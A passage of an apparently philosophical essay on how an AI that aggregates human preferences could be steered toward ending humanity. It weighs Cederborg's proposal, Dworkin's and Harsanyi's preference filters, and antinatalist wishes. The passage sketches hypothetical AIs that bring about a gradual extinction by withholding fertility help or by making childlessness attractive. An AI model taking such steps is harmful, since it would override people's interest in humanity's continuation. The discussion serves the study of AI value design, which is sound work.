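It would probably also let the AI deflect an asteroid. Under a rule that allows only changes that make nobody worse off, a single supporter of E could veto that. Under Cederborg's proposal, she could object to an AI that wanted to keep her alive, but the AI could save everyone else because they want to live, and her own survival would be a side effect. Cederborg does not say exactly how much influence is meaningful, so whether the supporter had enough in that case is open to dispute.

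The demand offers less protection against a gradual ending. If the AI stopped births by sterilising people, it would need a preference about those people, and they could resist it. But future generations can't influence the AI's preferences. An AI that merely wanted no new humans might withhold help from couples who could not conceive without it, or make life without children so attractive that few people chose to have them. Cederborg calls influence over preferences about oneself necessary for safety but far from sufficient, since an AI with no preference about Steve could still kill him by accident.

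### Who draws the line?

Someone has to decide which wishes are malicious or external, and the decision can change the result. Chang points out that Dworkin never defines a "good". If the satisfaction of seeing one's neighbours behave well is a good, everyone has a personal interest in how the neighbours behave, and the filter removes nothing. Dworkin must have meant something narrower, perhaps only what a person experiences physically or through the senses. The filter would then discard a scientist's wish that someone finish her work after her death, though a broader reading would count that wish as part of her own life's project. If many people have such projects, the choice of reading could decide whether births stop.

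Judging motives gives officials still more power. Harsanyi wanted to exclude preferences that come from compulsion or self-deception. He admitted that it can be hard to tell a disturbance from a genuine but unusual preference, and thought that the more incomprehensible and pointless someone's behaviour seems, the more likely a disturbance is. Most people find a longing for human extinction incomprehensible, so an official who applied this test to wishes could dismiss the whole minority as ill without answering their arguments.

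Defenders of filtering can reply that a community that filters nothing is also making a choice. Goodin argues, in a passage that Chang quotes, that deciding by adding up preferences already has consequences for which preferences can count. Chang claims only that some filtering is plausible, and doesn't offer a complete list of what to leave out. A community could start by excluding clear cases, such as wishes for torture, and still count the doubtful ones. That would address the threat of torment but have little effect on the minority's wish for E.

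### Better-sounding reasons

A filter for malice also gives people a reason to hide it. Someone who hates humanity only has to say that she wants to end suffering, and her whole stake in E counts again. The most hateful people may be the most willing to lie, while someone who admits to some resentment loses part of her influence. A community that relies on questionnaires would not detect the lie, though an AI that could read minds would.

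A filter that keeps only personal preferences would also discard a compassionate wish for E, so claiming to be compassionate wouldn't help her. She would have to make the wish sound personal, for example by saying that she can't bear to see or hear children. Chang accepts this kind of claim from people who don't want to encounter pornography in public, even if their reasons are moral. Under a raw sum, she could also claim that her distress was enormous.

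But a wish about one's own life is usually easier to satisfy than the wish about other people that it conceals. A person who can't bear to encounter children needs only a place to live without them. If she refuses that offer and still insists that births stop everywhere, she shows that her wish was about other people after all. Rights avoid this problem because nobody has to justify wanting to stay alive.

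### Is it fair to sincere moral views?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart reversed Dworkin's charge of double counting, arguing that leaving out someone's external preferences undercounts her and denies her equal concern. An antinatalist may care most about preventing births, and may have reached her view through years of honest thought. Leaving out external preferences gives that concern no weight, even though a neighbour who cares most about his garden has his concern counted in full.

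Dworkin replied that "double counting" only summarised his argument, which was that utilitarianism can't be neutral about a theory that contradicts it. A Nazi wants some people's wishes to count for less because of who they are. A utilitarian who tried to satisfy that wish would work against her own principle that everyone's wishes count equally.

This fits a Nazi much better than an antinatalist, who needn't think anyone counts for less. If the argument covers every theory that competes with utilitarianism, it excludes her view, but Chang notes that it then also excludes John Rawls's theory of justice. The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker suggested dropping only preferences that deny people's equal worth. His narrower filter would keep both the antinatalist's wish that births stop and the majority's wish that humanity go on, so a gradual ending would again depend on *r*.

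Chang thinks a utilitarian can count rival theories without contradicting herself, since she can consider a view false, argue against it and still give weight to the people who hold it. But he finds the result awkward. She would be acting much like a pollster, asking what others believe instead of working out what is true, and would have to sacrifice some people's own interests to a theory she rejects. At an *r* of 2,000, a utilitarian who thought the case for extinction mistaken would still have to end humanity for the sake of 1,000 people who found it convincing.

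A sincere person whose wish is not counted can still argue for it in public. If she wants births to stop because of the suffering of those who would be born, she can ask the community to count that suffering directly. The majority can ask it to count future happiness too. The decision would then depend on what future lives would be like, not on how many people were on each side. But many of the rules here count only people who are already alive. Under those rules, the good and bad in future lives could affect the decision only through the wishes that a filter removes.
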